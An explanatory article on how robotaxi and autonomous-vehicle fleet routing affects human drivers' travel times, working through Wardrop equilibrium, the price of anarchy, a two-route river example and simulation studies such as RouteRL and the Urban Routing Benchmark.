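# How Route Planning by Connected Autonomous Vehicles Affects Mileage, Emissions and Human Drivers

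## How routes are chosen and who pays for the choice

A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) drives itself and shares data with other vehicles or with a central operator. In a human-driven vehicle (HDV), a person chooses the route and drives. The two now share the streets of a growing number of cities, mostly because of robotaxis, the driverless cars that passengers hail with an app. Waymo, the market leader in the United States, offers rides in ten major metropolitan markets, according to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026), and plans to add more than 20 cities.

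Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, distinguish individual routing, in which each human driver takes the route with the lowest expected cost to that driver, from collective routing, in which a fleet operator assigns routes to all its cars centrally.

Operators mostly want quick trips, and collective routing could relieve congestion, since one operator can spread cars over several roads in a way that separate drivers can't. But a route that is quick for the fleet may make things worse for other people, and the quickest route is not always the shortest or the cleanest. Anyone assessing such a fleet (a city transport office, a regulator, the operator's own engineers) therefore needs to know what the software minimises and what it leaves out. Most of the evidence on collective routing comes from simulation, while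 the evidence on robotaxis driving empty comes from operating records. Interpreting either kind of evidence requires the mathematical ideas of equilibrium and optimum. The two-route example below is a calculation for an invented road network.

### What the software chooses

Ordinary navigation software minimises travel time unless it is set to do otherwise. According to Google's *Get alternative routes*, a documentation page for developers, the company's Routes API (the service through which other companies' software requests directions) returns the fastest route by default and up to three alternatives on request. The default ignores fuel and energy use, but developers can switch on an eco-friendly route, which takes account of the engine type.

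A robotaxi does much the same thing with a few more constraints. Waymo tells passengers that the car plans its route before the trip starts, can change it on the way, and may take a route that a human driver would not, for example to avoid a busy intersection. An earlier version of the help page also listed construction zones, traffic and the boundaries of the service territory as factors in the route. The fare depends on the most direct route, so a detour adds some time to the trip but does not raise the fare. Waymo explains detours on these pages but gives no formula, so an assessor would have to ask the company how it weighs travel time against distance.

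When a passenger gets out, somebody has to decide where the empty car goes. Uber and Lyft largely leave that to their drivers, but in a robotaxi fleet the operator decides. Afèche and colleagues model this decision in detail. After each trip, the fleet manager can leave the car where it is, send it empty to another district, or send it back to the depot to charge. Charging comes up often because the electric Jaguar that Waymo uses has a range of about 250 miles, which continuous driving at urban speeds can use up in roughly six hours. The manager maximises profit, meaning fares minus the cost of moving empty cars. The model keeps the travel time between any two districts constant, however many cars the manager sends. That is a sensible simplification for a study of batteries, but it leaves out the congestion the fleet might cause, which a city would want to know about.

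The operator must also choose where idle cars wait and which car picks up which rider. *The Robotaxi Placement Problem* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) treats both choices as a single mathematical problem. An operator positions *k* idle cars, knowing the probability that a rider will appear at each place. Then *k* riders appear at random, and each car serves exactly one of them. The goal is to minimize the expected total distance between cars and their riders. Because each car serves only one rider, sending the nearest car can leave the next rider with a much longer wait. Placing cars at random, in proportion to where riders are likely to appear, gives an expected total at most twice the minimum. In tests on New York ride-hailing data, a refined version of random placement came very close to a much slower exact method. The total leaves out the empty distance cars drive to reach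 their waiting places.

The objectives of fastest trip, shortest pickup and highest profit all leave out the travel time of people outside the fleet.

### Equilibrium, optimum and the cost to others

The usual description of traffic without a central operator dates from Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects* (1952). Planners at the time judged a proposed road by making rather arbitrary guesses about speeds and assuming that every vehicle would take the quickest route. Wardrop pointed out that a route slows down as more vehicles use it, and offered two criteria for where traffic might settle. Under the first, now called user equilibrium, all routes in use take the same time and any unused route would take longer, so no driver can arrive sooner by changing route alone. Under the second, called the system optimum, the average journey time of all vehicles, and therefore their total travel time,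 is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the equilibrium was more likely in practice and the optimum more efficient. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, also judged that real city traffic is probably closer to the user equilibrium. In an invented example with three routes, Wardrop found that the optimum saved little time, so coordination does not always bring large savings.

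Equilibrium and optimum differ because drivers don't bear all the delay they cause. A driver who joins a busy road loses some time in traffic and also makes everyone else on that road slightly later, but has no reason to consider their delay. Economists call the delay to others an external cost, an idea that Correa and colleagues trace to Dupuit in 1849 and to Pigou and Knight in the 1920s. The usual measure of it on a road is the marginal cost, the extra travel time that one more vehicle imposes on everyone else. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measure it directly. They simulate a day of traffic with and without one vehicle, keeping all other routes and departure times fixed, and add up the changes in everyone else's travel time.

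Where a formula gives the travel time on a road, calculus does the same job. Let t(q) be the travel time when q vehicles use the road. One more vehicle delays each of the others by t′(q), the slope of the curve, so the marginal cost is q × t′(q). At the user equilibrium, t(q) is equal on all routes in use. At the system optimum the equal quantity is t(q) + q × t′(q), the driver's own time plus the delay to others, as Wardrop had already worked out. Drivers who had to count that whole sum, because of a toll for instance, would therefore settle at the optimum without any central control. (Some theorists use "marginal cost" for the whole sum, including the driver's own time, so it pays to check which version a study reports.)

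Drivers who choose their routes separately can all end up with longer trips than necessary, as the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 in a paper now available in English as Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In his example, six units of traffic have two routes from start to finish, each with a stretch that clogs easily and a long stretch that doesn't. Three units take each route and, if the times are minutes, every trip lasts 83 minutes. Then a short connecting road opens that lets drivers use both easily clogged stretches and skip both long ones. This path takes 70 minutes at first, so drivers move to it until two units use each of the three paths and every trip lasts 92 minutes. No driver gains by switching back alone, but closing the new road would save everyone nine minutes. A fleet operator that opens up a shortcut human drivers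 had not been using can therefore make the whole network slower. Central control of routes can also leave drivers better off, even those who think they know a quicker way.

The price of anarchy is the usual measure of how much time is lost when drivers choose their own routes. It is total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum, for the worst case in some class of road networks. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if the travel time on every road rises in a straight line with the number of vehicles, the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network. A network of two roads reaches that limit. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Drivers choosing for themselves all take the second road, since it is never slower than the first, and everyone needs an hour.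 If half the drivers took each road, one half would need 30 minutes and the other 60, an average of 45. If travel time can rise with traffic in any way, the ratio has no upper limit, though the equilibrium still never takes more total time than the best possible routing of twice as much traffic.

On real roads, delay rises more and more steeply as traffic increases. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, calculated the limit on the price of anarchy for such roads as about 1.63 when delay grows with the square of traffic and about 1.90 when it grows with the cube. He also proved that two parallel roads are enough to produce the worst case, which is some justification for using a two-road example to think about total travel time in a whole city. All of these bounds assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. That is reasonable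 for commuters but not for a fleet that controls a fifth of the cars, so the bounds describe a city before such a fleet arrives. They also cover only travel time, so people may still drive long detours in a network with a perfect price of anarchy.

### Two routes across a river

The example that follows comes from Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, who used it to simulate what happens when a fleet replaces some of the human drivers in a city. In their setting 1,000 drivers must cross a river during the same period and can choose between two routes. Route A is short and narrow, and route B is longer and wider. If q is the number of vehicles on a route, the travel times in minutes are:

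- Route A: t = 5 × (1 + (q/500)²)
- Route B: t = 15 × (1 + (q/800)²)

Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500 drivers. Route B takes 15 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 800. A trip takes twice as long on a route at capacity as on an empty one, and the time climbs steeply beyond that. The 1,000 drivers fill 77% of the combined capacity, so traffic is moderate.

Jamróz and colleagues give only travel times. The lengths of 4 km for route A and 12 km for route B are assumptions added here so that the same example can also be used for distance and emissions. These lengths imply a speed of 48 km/h on both routes when the road is empty.

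Suppose first that every driver takes the faster route. A is much faster than B when few drivers use it, so drivers keep choosing A until it is no longer faster. That happens when about 755 of them are on A and 245 on B, and everyone then needs 16.4 minutes. This is called the user equilibrium.

At the system optimum, one more car would add the same total travel time on either route, counting its own time and the delay it causes others. That added time is 5 × (1 + 3(q/500)²) on A and 15 × (1 + 3(q/800)²) on B. The two are equal, at about 26.4 minutes, when 597 drivers take A and 403 take B.

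| | User equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on A | 755 | 597 |
| Drivers on B | 245 | 403 |
| Time on A (minutes) | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Time on B (minutes) | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| Average time (minutes) | 16.4 | 14.8 |
| Delay to others from one more car on A (minutes) | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Delay to others from one more car on B (minutes) | 2.8 | 7.6 |

As the last two rows show, both routes take a driver 16.4 minutes at the equilibrium, so the driver has no reason to prefer either one. But each car on A adds a combined 22.8 minutes to the other drivers' trips, while each car on B adds only 2.8. Moving one car from A to B would save the other drivers about 20 minutes in total while barely changing the travel time of the person who moves, but no driver at the equilibrium is rewarded for switching.

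Moving 158 cars from A to B cuts the average trip from 16.4 to 14.8 minutes, close to a tenth. The ratio of the two averages is 1.11, well under the limit of 1.63 for curves of this shape. This ratio also means that no routing scheme can save more than a tenth of the equilibrium travel time on these two roads with this many drivers.

The saving is uneven, though. The 597 drivers on route A save 4.3 minutes each, while the 403 on route B lose 2.4 minutes each. Of those 403, 245 were on route B all along and lose time because other drivers moved onto their road.

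That is an improvement in the average trip but not in the slowest one. Braess and colleagues judge a traffic pattern by its slowest trip and ask in a footnote whether anyone can be required to accept a long drive so that the average falls. By their measure, the equilibrium is already the best possible pattern in this example, since any shift from A to B pushes B above 16.4 minutes. A city that aims to lower the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, that some residents will have longer trips so that others can have shorter ones. It could rotate the burden by sending different cars over route B each day, but human drivers won't arrange that among themselves, so someone else would have to.

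Real drivers also don't always take the faster route. Some prefer a riverside road, and others don't know that the other way is faster that day. Jamróz and colleagues therefore give each simulated driver a fixed personal taste for one route or the other, plus a small chance of choosing at random. With their default spread of tastes, the logit formula, a standard formula for such choices that they also present, gives about 670 drivers on A. Those drivers need 14.0 minutes, the ones on B need 17.5, and the average is 15.2. This is closer to the optimum than the equilibrium that would result if every driver simply chose the faster route. However, a fleet without personal tastes can take advantage of the 3.5-minute gap by sending its cars over A, which moves traffic back towards the equilibrium and away from the optimum.

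How a fleet uses that gap depends on its goal. In the simulations, the operator predicts each day how many human drivers will take each route, then splits its own vehicles among the routes to minimise a weighted sum of the fleet's total travel time and the human drivers'. Putting all the weight on the fleet gives selfish routing, which minimises only the travel time of the vehicle or fleet choosing the route. Equal weights give social routing, which minimises the total travel time of all vehicles, including human-driven ones. Jamróz and colleagues also tested other goals, such as making human drivers as late as possible.

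A selfish fleet does not behave quite like a crowd of selfish drivers, because its operator counts the delay that its cars cause one another. If fleet vehicles make up a tenth of the traffic on route A at the equilibrium, then of the 22.8 minutes of delay that one more fleet car causes others, about 2.3 fall on the fleet itself and 20.5 on human drivers. As the fleet share (the percentage of all vehicles that belong to the fleet) grows, more of the delay falls on the fleet's own cars, and the operator has more reason to avoid causing it. When the fleet makes up all the traffic, selfish and social routing are the same, and the operator sends about 60% of its cars over A, as at the optimum. The problem arises at intermediate shares, when the fleet is big enough to change traffic but most of the people it delays are not its customers.

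A good average travel time can hide most of this, so an assessment has to measure several other things as well:

- The time of human drivers, kept apart from the fleet's time and from the average.
- Distance. The optimum sends 158 more drivers over a route three times as long, and robotaxis add the kilometres they drive empty.
- Emissions, which depend on both distance and congestion, so that a fleet can improve one while it worsens the other.
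- Predictability, or how much the duration of the same trip changes from day to day.
- Extra trips. If the average crossing becomes a tenth quicker, some people who used to stay at home or take the train will drive.
- Where the burden falls, meaning which streets carry the diverted cars and who lives on them. Along route B, that is 158 more cars in the same period.

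## Setting up a before-and-after comparison

Each of these measures is a change, so an assessor first needs a record of traffic without the fleet. Nobody can observe the same city on the same morning both with and without the fleet, so researchers simulate a city for hundreds of days and replace some of its human drivers with fleet cars partway through. Much of the resulting evidence comes from one project, COeXISTENCE at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, which also produced most of the software, so independent replication would be valuable.

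### The test, step by step

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, the preprint of the river-crossing study, describe a short version of the test that lasts 400 simulated days. Psarou and colleagues run a much longer one on real street maps. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose a road network and a list of trips, each with an origin, a destination and a departure time. Psarou and colleagues use Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 trips, and Provins in France, with 523.
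2. Let simulated human drivers repeat the same trips every day, adjusting their routes, until traffic settles. Jamróz and colleagues allow 100 days for this and Psarou and colleagues 300.
3. Record the baseline. In the river example this takes another 100 days.
4. Convert a share of the drivers to the fleet. Each fleet car inherits the origin, destination, departure time and possible routes of the driver it replaces.
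5. Let the fleet learn. With two routes the operator can simply calculate the best split each day. On a real map the cars use multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), a method in which many vehicles learn route choices at once by trial and reward. Psarou and colleagues train them for 10,000 simulated days, or more than 27 years of daily trips.
6. Let the human drivers readjust. In the river example they never stop adjusting, while in Ingolstadt and Provins they stop learning when the fleet arrives.
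7. Measure over a fixed window, which is 100 days in both studies. Psarou and colleagues switch off the fleet's learning first.
8. Repeat everything with new random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws, so a new seed gives a new run of luck. Jamróz and colleagues reran their main experiment ten times for selected fleet shares, and Psarou and colleagues ran three replications.

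### How the simulated drivers choose

A simulated driver has an expected travel time for each route and updates it after every trip:

new expectation = (1 − α) × old expectation + α × today's time

Jamróz and colleagues set α to 0.2, so a driver who expected 15 minutes on route A and needed 20 will expect 16 the next day. The driver learns nothing about route B that day, so one bad morning on B can put someone off it for a long time. To prevent this, the model makes each driver pick a route at random on one day in ten. The model describes commuters who rely on memory fairly well, but it fits less well for someone with a navigation app, who sees the time on both routes before leaving.

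The fixed personal tastes in the river example are bonuses or penalties in minutes, one for each driver and route, drawn once from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail). A number called β sets the spread. At the default of β = 5 the standard deviation is about 6.4 minutes, so plenty of people knowingly take the slower road. Over many drivers, these tastes produce the logit formula:

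share on A = exp(−T_A/β) / (exp(−T_A/β) + exp(−T_B/β))

Here T_A and T_B are the expected times. If A is 3.5 minutes faster, the formula puts 67% of drivers on A when β is 5, 97% when β is 1, and 52% when β is 50.

The results depend heavily on β, because it determines how much time a fleet can save by taking faster routes that human drivers miss. Jamróz and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 1,000 and found that a selfish fleet gained the most when human choices were most random, especially when the fleet was small. A city without local data on how its drivers choose routes should therefore test several values.

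### What SUMO, RouteRL and URB supply

In the river example, a formula turns the number of cars into a travel time. On a real map, travel times come from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that moves each car individually along the streets, so delays result from cars getting in each other's way.

RouteRL, the software layer on top, takes a street map and a list of trips, runs the human learning phase, converts drivers to the fleet, trains the fleet and tests it (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025, *RouteRL*). It offers three models of human route choice, one of them from Gawron's (1998) doctoral thesis, *Simulation-Based Traffic Assignment*. The fleet's objective can range from selfish to malicious (trying to delay everyone else).

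In RouteRL, fleet cars accelerate and keep their distance exactly as human drivers do, so any difference in travel time comes from routing alone. Every car also picks its route before leaving and sticks to it until the next day, so the software can't simulate a fleet rerouting around an accident.

The Urban Routing Benchmark (URB), built with RouteRL, lets researchers compare algorithms on the same set of tests. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) supplies 29 real road networks with realistic trips. Of these, 25 are small pieces of the Paris region, according to COeXISTENCE's *OpenURB*, the page for a later variant. In the main test, human drivers learn for 200 days, 40% of them join the fleet, the fleet trains for 6,000 days, and measurement lasts 100 days.

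The benchmark compares four learning algorithms. In IQL and IPPO, each car learns on its own, while in QMIX and MAPPO the cars share some information during training. The table gives the fleet's average trip time in minutes, from COeXISTENCE's *Urban Routing Benchmark*, the project's results page. The figures for the learning algorithms are averages over five runs.

| How the fleet chooses | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
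|---|---|---|---|
| *All drivers before the fleet* | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IPPO | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.71 |
| IQL | 3.53 | 3.01 | 4.81 |
| MAPPO | 3.51 | 3.05 | 4.82 |
| QMIX | 3.21 | 3.14 | 4.87 |
| Simple central rule ("greedy") | 3.01 | 2.74 | 4.24 |
| Fastest route on an empty road | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Random route | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

In Ingolstadt, three of the four learning algorithms did no better than picking routes at random, and a simple central rule beat all four in every town. The learning algorithms also lengthened the average trip by 30 to 90 metres and lowered the average speed by 0.2 to 1.0 km/h, while the simple rule left distance unchanged.

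So the results of a test like URB depend at least as much on the algorithm as on the city. A bad result may mean that the algorithm learned poorly, and an operator with better software could do much better on the same streets. Psarou and colleagues used a different algorithm and 4,000 more days of training in Ingolstadt and Provins, and their fleet was faster than the drivers it replaced.

### What to compare the fleet with

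The river example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a selfish fleet replaces a tenth of the 1,000 drivers, and the other 900 keep choosing by the logit formula with β = 5. Once traffic settles, the average crossing time for the fleet and human drivers combined would be 15.3 minutes.

Before the fleet arrived, the same drivers averaged 15.2 minutes per trip, so the fleet has made trips very slightly longer. But if the textbook user equilibrium of 16.4 minutes is used as the "before" figure, the same fleet seems to save drivers a minute on average. Compared with the system optimum of 14.8 minutes, trips with the fleet take about half a minute longer. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct, but an assessor who sees only one can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

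For most purposes, the right baseline is settled traffic before the fleet arrives, because residents will compare the new conditions with that. The system optimum shows how much any routing scheme could still gain. Jamróz and colleagues report this as an "optimality gap", the average trip minus the shortest possible average. The optimum is easy to calculate for two roads but much harder for a city, and most well-known traffic simulators don't provide it.

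A third baseline is the same fleet, with the same cars and passengers, but routed as human drivers would drive. In RouteRL, this gives the same result as using traffic before the fleet, because each fleet car makes exactly the trip of the driver it replaced. The results would differ for a real robotaxi service, whose cars start from different places and drive some distance empty. An operator needs this baseline to separate the effect of its routing software from the effect of its whole business.

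### Other choices that change the answer

If the 900 human drivers in the same example stop adapting once the fleet arrives, the fleet's average trip becomes about 18 seconds shorter and the human drivers' about 21 seconds longer. If they do adapt, the fleet's average trip becomes about 50 seconds shorter and theirs only about 14 seconds longer. As route A slows down, some human drivers switch to route B, which limits their own delay and makes room for the fleet. In this case, assuming that human drivers don't adapt therefore overstates the harm to them and understates the fleet's gain. It is an open question whether the same holds on a real street map.

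Researchers keep human drivers' behavior fixed because a fleet learns more easily when everyone else is predictable. But that is a strong assumption over 10,000 simulated days, and a careful test would let the humans readjust at the end. COeXISTENCE's outline of a typical experiment ends with that step, and then gives the fleet a chance to refine its own routes. The river study errs in the other direction on one point, by letting its operator know in advance exactly how many human drivers will take each road.

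The list of routes is usually fixed as well. In Ingolstadt each trip has only four options, so the test can't show what residents may worry about most, a fleet finding a shortcut through quiet streets that human drivers had ignored. A city can check for this by adding such streets to the list and running the test again.

Trips and departure times don't change either. Nobody travels more because the roads have improved, and no car drives empty to its next passenger. The extra 30 to 90 metres per trip in URB therefore come only from detours, and a real service would add the distance its cars drive empty.

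The fleet's share of traffic can even determine whether it harms or helps human drivers. Jamróz and colleagues tested shares from 0 to 100% and found that, with their default settings, a selfish fleet harmed the remaining human drivers when its share was below about 25% and helped them when it was above. URB's main test uses 40%, far more than any robotaxi service has today. A regulator should ask for results at the share the operator expects to reach in the next few years, and at a few higher ones. OpenURB lets the share change during the test, with an option that makes drivers more or less likely to switch between human and autonomous driving depending on which group is travelling faster.

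### Signs of a bad test

Some problems are visible from the results table alone:

- The only figure is the average for all vehicles. With a selfish 40% fleet in Ingolstadt, Psarou and colleagues found that this average improved by 0.5% while human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer.
- The people before and after are different. URB compares everyone before the fleet with only the drivers who stay human afterwards. In Saint-Arnoult the average rises from 3.15 minutes to 3.24 or 3.25, and in their conference slides Akman, Psarou and colleagues, in *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that the fleet disadvantages humans. But the figure is almost the same under every method, random routing included. More likely, the drivers who stayed human had slightly longer trips to begin with. Psarou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each group with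 its own earlier times.
- There is only one run, or only the best one. On URB's results page, QMIX beat human drivers in Saint-Arnoult in four runs out of five, yet its average over all five was worse than the average before the fleet. Four runs at about 3.1 minutes and one at about 3.6 would produce the published figures.
- Nobody tried a simple rule. Without the rows for random and greedy routing, the URB table would show four algorithms of roughly similar quality and give no hint that all of them were poor.
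- The roads are too quiet. In Saint-Arnoult the fleet did as well as it ever did by taking the route that is fastest on an empty road, so there was probably little congestion for clever routing to relieve or make worse.

It is harder to see whether traffic had settled before measurement began. The SUMO simulator's manual page *Dynamic User Assignment* describes a tool that repeatedly reassigns routes to get travel times to stop changing. It runs 50 rounds by default, but results can still vary after 1,000, and routes chosen with a logit model can keep switching back and forth.

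The usual check is the relative gap, which measures how much longer all trips took in total than they would have if each had taken only as long as its fastest route. A gap near zero means traffic has reached the user equilibrium. Aimsun, another traffic simulator, also uses this check, according to its manual page *Dynamic Traffic Assignment*.

But the gap never reaches zero when drivers have personal tastes. In the river example, the two routes still differ by 3.5 minutes once logit traffic has settled, which is a gap of about 8%. Simon, Schiller and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing the relative gap for measuring the convergence*, point out that the standard formula only suits drivers who always take the fastest route, and propose a version for logit models. A simpler safeguard is to plot the average travel time for each day and see whether it is still drifting when measurement begins.

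### What real streets can tell

Field data can test parts of the simulation before any fleet exists. If the simulated human-only city doesn't reproduce measured travel times and traffic counts on the main roads, there is little point in adding a fleet to it. COeXISTENCE's demandify tool adjusts the simulated trips until congestion matches real measurements. A planned road closure is also a good test of the human model, because the city can use the model to predict where drivers will go and then check the prediction against traffic counts.

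Measuring the fleet's effect is much harder, because the effect is likely to be small. An increase of 1.7% on a 15-minute trip is about 15 seconds. Suppose the average time on a corridor varies between weekdays with a standard deviation of one minute, which isn't extreme. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, a study would then need about 250 weekdays of data before the fleet arrives and 250 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Over those two years, roadworks, fuel prices and new housing will also have changed the traffic. Comparing the corridor with a similar one that the fleet doesn't serve would remove some of that noise, as would measuring traffic when the service pauses or its boundary moves.

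Operators don't publish the information that would shorten this work considerably: the quantity their software minimises, the routes it considered for each trip, and the predicted and actual times on the route it chose. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a fleet is routing selfishly, or even whether it is coordinating its cars. The city can still collect its own data for the comparison if it starts measuring before the fleet arrives.

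## Comparing travel times of human drivers and the fleet

With a baseline, an assessor can check separately whether trips by the remaining human drivers take longer than before, and whether the fleet's cars take less time than the drivers they replaced. All the evidence in this section comes from simulation and calculation.

### Where a fleet's advantage comes from

An operator with cars on routes A and B knows how long each takes, while a commuter who drove A this morning can only guess about B. Jamróz and colleagues list this among several advantages that a fleet has over individual drivers. The operator can also predict how human drivers will split between the routes tomorrow, and can choose routes for all its cars together so that they don't delay one another. Its software compares actual travel times, whereas people act on what they believe or prefer. The operator can also change its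 whole plan overnight, while the simulated human drivers adjust a little each day.

On the river crossing, a small fleet gains almost entirely because its cars don't choose routes out of habit. Choosing routes jointly only starts to matter when the fleet makes up about a tenth of the traffic.

### A hundred cars on the river crossing

Suppose 650 of the 1,000 drivers habitually take route A and the other 350 take route B. The trip takes 13.5 minutes on A and 17.9 minutes on B, and the mean across all drivers is 15.0 minutes. A fleet then replaces 100 of the drivers in proportion, 65 from A and 35 from B, and sends all its cars via A. There are now 685 cars on A and 315 on B.

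Before anyone adapts, road A takes 14.4 minutes and road B takes 17.3. The fleet's cars all take A, so their trips are 37 seconds shorter than the average for the drivers they replaced. The 900 remaining human drivers average 15.4 minutes, 25 seconds more than before, and the mean for everyone rises from 15.0 to 15.3 minutes. Human drivers on A lose 56 seconds each, while those on B save 33 seconds because 35 cars have left their road. In total, the human drivers lose 375 minutes and the fleet saves 61, a ratio of about six to one.

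Sending every car via A is only slightly better for the operator than sending one of them via B. The last car takes 14.4 minutes via A and delays the other 99 by a combined 2.7 minutes, for a total of 17.1 minutes, compared with 17.3 if it went via B. With a slightly larger fleet, the operator would send some cars via B. At this size, though, 100 separate drivers who each took the faster road would have produced the same traffic.

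### Five objectives

Besides selfish and social routing, Jamróz and colleagues tested three objectives that weight the fleet's time and the human drivers' time differently. A negative weight means the operator tries to make that time longer. The table gives the weights for all five objectives, followed by a calculation of what each would mean for the 100 cars on the first day.

| Objective | Weight on fleet | Weight on humans | Fleet cars on A | Fleet average (min) | Human average (min) | Everyone (min) |
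|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 100 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Social | 1 | 1 | 12 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19.0 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | 100 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | 100 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.3 |

An operator might choose the altruistic objective if its fleet carries goods that are not urgent. It might choose the malicious one to drive other vehicles out of part of the network and control that part later. The disruptive objective is meant to slow human drivers with less delay to the fleet than the malicious one, but with these weights the operator would still accept up to nine extra minutes of fleet travel time to add one minute to human drivers' travel time.

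Selfish, malicious and disruptive operators all make the same choice here, because the road that is fastest for the fleet is also the road where its cars delay the most people. The simulations gave similar results for all three types of operator when the fleet's share was small. So a city that sees a small fleet crowding onto a busy road can't tell from that alone whether the operator intends harm.

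The social and altruistic fleets lower the average travel time, but their own passengers would spend three or four minutes longer in the car than the drivers they replaced. A commercial operator is unlikely to choose such routing voluntarily.

### What the 400-day simulation found

The 400-day simulation gives everyone time to adjust, whereas the first-day calculation stops before people react. Jamróz and colleagues compare the last 100 days of the simulation with the 100 days before the fleet arrived, using four ratios. For each ratio, a value above 1 is good for the group in its name. The values below are for the 100 selfish cars on their first day.

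- CAV advantage: human drivers' time after the change, divided by the fleet's time. Here it is 1.07.
- Effect of changing to CAV: human drivers' time before, divided by the fleet's time after. Here it is 1.04.
- Effect of remaining HDV: human drivers' time before, divided by their time after. Here it is 0.97.
- Perceived effect of remaining HDV: the same ratio with each driver's personal taste for the route, in minutes, added to the travel time.

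The CAV advantage is the easiest measure to misread because it combines the time the fleet saved with the time human drivers lost. At a value of 1.07, the fleet saved only 4%, not 7%. An operator could raise this ratio by slowing human drivers, without shortening any passenger's trip.

At small fleet shares, the simulation gave the same pattern as the first-day calculation. Selfish, malicious and disruptive fleets saved time while human drivers lost it, and social and altruistic fleets lost time themselves. Jamróz and colleagues reran the simulation ten times and found the core results significant at p < 0.001. The results are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in the random draws, but this doesn't show how well the model represents a real city.

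At larger shares, the malicious and disruptive fleets made traffic swing back and forth and could slow everyone down, including themselves. For a selfish fleet, the turning point for human drivers was a share of about 25%.

### Why a bigger selfish fleet can be better for everyone else

A simple calculation reproduces the turning point. In it, human drivers choose by the logit formula with β = 5, without the random choice on one day in ten, and each day the operator picks the best split for the fleet given what the human drivers are doing. The table below shows averages once traffic has settled.

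| Fleet share | Fleet cars sent over A | Fleet average (min) | Human average (min) | Everyone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 15.16 | 15.16 |
| 10% | 100% | 14.32 | 15.39 | 15.29 |
| 20% | 75% | 14.99 | 15.28 | 15.22 |
| 25% | 69% | 15.12 | 15.20 | 15.18 |
| 30% | 65% | 15.19 | 15.12 | 15.14 |
| 50% | 59% | 15.25 | 14.75 | 15.00 |
| 100% | 60% | 14.82 | – | 14.82 |

Once the fleet exceeds about 11% of traffic, the operator begins sending some cars over the slow road to keep A quick for the rest of the fleet. Human drivers on A also benefit, and the operator can't charge them for it. When the fleet's share reaches somewhere between 25% and 30%, they become better off than they were before the fleet arrived, and better off than the fleet's passengers.

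Jamróz and colleagues report in their results that at large shares the fleet's cars end up slower than the drivers they replaced, but in their discussion they say the cars end up faster. In this calculation the cars are a few seconds slower at 30% and 50%, and become faster again only when the fleet has most of the traffic. This is partly because the operator plans one day at a time. It could have kept its travel time at 15.16 minutes at any share by copying how human drivers had split between the routes, so an operator that planned further ahead would do better than the table suggests, possibly at other drivers' expense.

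Travel times also vary more between drivers when the average is lower. Jamróz and colleagues measure this variation as an "equity gap", the standard deviation of all drivers' travel times on a given day. On the river crossing, the gap is about 1.7 minutes before the fleet arrives and 3.3 minutes at the system optimum, because one road is then much faster than the other. A large social fleet reaches that optimum, and a large selfish one comes close.

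In another experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet depending on how long they expected the trip to take in a CAV and by driving themselves. When time was the only benefit of riding in a CAV, a selfish fleet typically settled at around 20% of traffic. That is below the turning point, so human drivers were worse off and the fleet better off. Extra benefits, such as not having to drive, produced larger fleets.

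Malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the largest shares, presumably because they made driving yourself less attractive. Jamróz and colleagues infer that such strategies might tempt an operator. The worry is reasonable, but they also say that nobody understands this kind of switching well, and their model of it is deliberately simple.

### Traffic levels and habits

Jamróz and colleagues varied the number of drivers from 250 to 2,600 on two roads with a combined capacity of 1,300. A selfish fleet gains a lot in light traffic. With 250 drivers, road A takes about 6 minutes and road B about 15, yet the logit formula still assigns 14% of people to B. A 10% fleet that sends every car via A saves about 74 seconds a trip, while human drivers lose about two seconds. In gridlock with 2,600 drivers, the two roads take about 46 and 47 minutes, so the fleet gains little by choosing between them.

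For traffic in between, the article's text and chart caption are inconsistent about whether the fleet or the human drivers do better at high shares. The human drivers do better in the 50% row of the table above, which supports the caption.

Drivers' route-choice habits matter more than congestion in applying these results. When people nearly always take the faster road, there is hardly any gap in travel time between the roads for a small selfish fleet to use. With β = 1 instead of 5, the same 10% fleet shortens the human drivers' average trip by about three seconds.

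In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) studied a selfish fleet among human drivers who are at an exact user equilibrium, with everyone travelling between the same two points. They proved that if a fleet of some size uses only routes that human drivers also use, neither that fleet nor any smaller one changes total travel time. For every fleet car that moves onto a road, a human driver moves off it. In their example with three parallel roads, the threshold was about 25%. The match with the figure of Jamróz and colleagues is a coincidence, since their turning point marks where harm ends, while fleets below this threshold have no effect on total travel time. On the river crossing, the threshold is about 34%. A fleet below that size would send 72% of its cars over B, human drivers would shift to A to fill the space, and every trip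 would still take 16.4 minutes.

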